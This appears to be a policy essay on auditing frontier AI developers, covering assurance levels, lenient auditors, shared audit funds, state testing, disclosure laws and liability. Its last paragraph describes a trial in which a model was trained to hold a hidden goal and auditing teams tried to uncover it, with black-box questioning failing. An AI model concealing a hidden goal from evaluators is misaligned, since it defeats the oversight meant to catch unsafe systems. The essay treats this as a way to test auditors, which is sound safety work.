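In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit can support. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the developer tells them. Higher levels require more access and cover more of the company. At the fourth, auditors check continuously and use methods that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

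Assurance levels help by distinguishing audits that would otherwise share a label. Suppose 100 developers have a basic audit, another 100 have a deep one, and half of each group are safe. Both audits pass 90% of safe developers, but the basic audit also passes 60% of unsafe ones, while the deep audit passes only 10%. A developer that passes the basic audit then has a 60% chance of being safe, and one that passes the deep audit has a 90% chance. If both call themselves "audited", readers can be only 72% confident that either is safe. With separate levels, readers can be 90% confident in a developer that passed the deep audit, which gives developers a reason to pay for it.

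Numbered levels also avoid some of the confusion that Harbaugh and colleagues found when labels multiply, because readers can see that a third-level audit is meant to be more demanding than a first-level one. Levels can also give readers some information about evidence they are not allowed to see. For example, METR cannot publish what Anthropic redacted, but a level could show what kind of access METR had when it reached its conclusions.

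However, the levels mostly describe an auditor's access, time and methods, and a lenient auditor can have all three. Suppose one audits another 100 developers at the deep level and passes them all, though only half are safe. Now 95 safe developers and 55 unsafe ones hold deep certificates, so the chance that a holder is safe falls from 90% to 63%. The deep label is then worth little more than the basic one. SOC 2 has a similar weakness. Its Type II report requires more evidence than its Type I, but the extra evidence did not settle whether Delve's auditors had really done the tests.

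This is why the proposal also needs what Brundage and colleagues call an "auditor of auditors", a body to oversee the evaluators. To protect the levels, it would have to see the unredacted evidence, repeat some of the tests and stop a careless firm from using a level it had not earned. It would also need income that did not grow with the number of firms it approved, or it could become lenient itself.

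### Paying for audits without choosing the auditor

Developers would have less influence over their evaluators if they paid into a common fund, because a developer that disliked a report could not punish its evaluator by withholding the next fee. If each of the six companies in the accord contributed $20 million a year, the fund would have $120 million to spend on evaluators.

The fund would be safer under a regulator or an independent board than under the joint control of the six companies. Together, the companies could cut off a critical evaluator's funding as effectively as any single client could, and they might agree more readily on a lenient one. Payments would also have to be compulsory or fixed for several years, because a voluntary fund has to keep its contributors happy.

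An insurer or a large customer could commission an audit instead, though mainly for risks that produce regular claims, such as an agent that leaks data. Governments could pay for evaluations of dangers to the public, as they do at AISI, but their budgets depend on politics. None of these arrangements guarantees evaluators access, so a fund's rules would also have to require developers to admit the evaluators it sends.

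### State testing, published evidence and liability

Some people would rather rely less on private certificates. Government testers do not need to attract clients, so they lack the main commercial reason to be lenient. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to releases. It would also close the gap in voluntary testing that let Anthropic release Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI.

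Government testing has its own weaknesses. AISI has shown that a capable institute can set up a test badly, and its American counterpart has far fewer resources. Trump doubted that outsiders could easily examine such complex models. If a government's institute is the only tester, there will be no rival report to compare with its results and reveal any leniency towards the country's own companies.

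California's 2025 law, SB 53, emphasises disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It also directly addresses optimistic self-assessment by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

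A lenient evaluator does less harm when readers can examine the evidence, because they can point out what it missed. METR could raise its objections to Anthropic's employee survey because Anthropic had described the survey in detail. But developers withhold some evidence for good reasons, such as to keep cyberattack instructions from criminals, and someone still has to assess that evidence for everyone else. Ziosi accepts that California will have to strengthen its system of evaluators.

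Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks reducing AI's risks requires robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to want an accurate audit, whoever chooses the auditor. The Dodd-Frank Act instead exposed the evaluators to lawsuits, which seems to have made them too pessimistic. Lawsuits are becoming a more real threat to developers. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

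Liability works best for harms a company could afford to pay for. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. It would have no financial reason to spend $6 billion to prevent the disaster, even though prevention would be worth over eight times that to society. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

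### Why remedies from other markets may not transfer

Researchers in other markets could use data from hundreds of factories or millions of emissions tests. Only six companies have signed the accord, so it would take much longer to find out whether one of their auditors was lenient.

Suppose each client of a strict evaluator has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, and each client of a lenient one has a 5% chance. An observer who thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be strict or lenient watches its record with six clients.

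| Years without an accident | Chance of this record if strict | Chance if lenient | Resulting confidence that the evaluator is strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 50% |
| 1 | 94% | 74% | 56% |
| 10 | 55% | 5% | 92% |

It takes ten years without an accident to become fairly confident in an evaluator, and by then the models, the tests and probably the evaluator's staff will have changed. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are already evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. For the most serious risks, the first accident could leave no opportunity to replace the evaluator.

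The small number of developers also makes it harder to assign evaluators at random. An evaluator who moved between OpenAI and Anthropic would learn the secrets of two competitors, and both companies would have grounds to object. A rule could require separate teams or a waiting period, but there are so few qualified people that either requirement would leave some audits short of staff.

Back-checks have a different problem, which is that evaluators still lack an agreed scale. New York's impact ratio shows that a law can prescribe an exact calculation for AI, but also that such a calculation can leave out a lot. If a government chose a precise test of catastrophic risk too early, developers might aim to do well on it while the danger lay in something it didn't measure.

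An overseer could instead regularly test evaluators on models with planted faults and publish each evaluator's results, without waiting for a real model to cause harm. In a 2025 trial of this kind, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send it questions, did not. However, a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Evaluators might also try harder in a trial than on a paying client's model, unless the overseer could slip the faulty model into their ordinary work.
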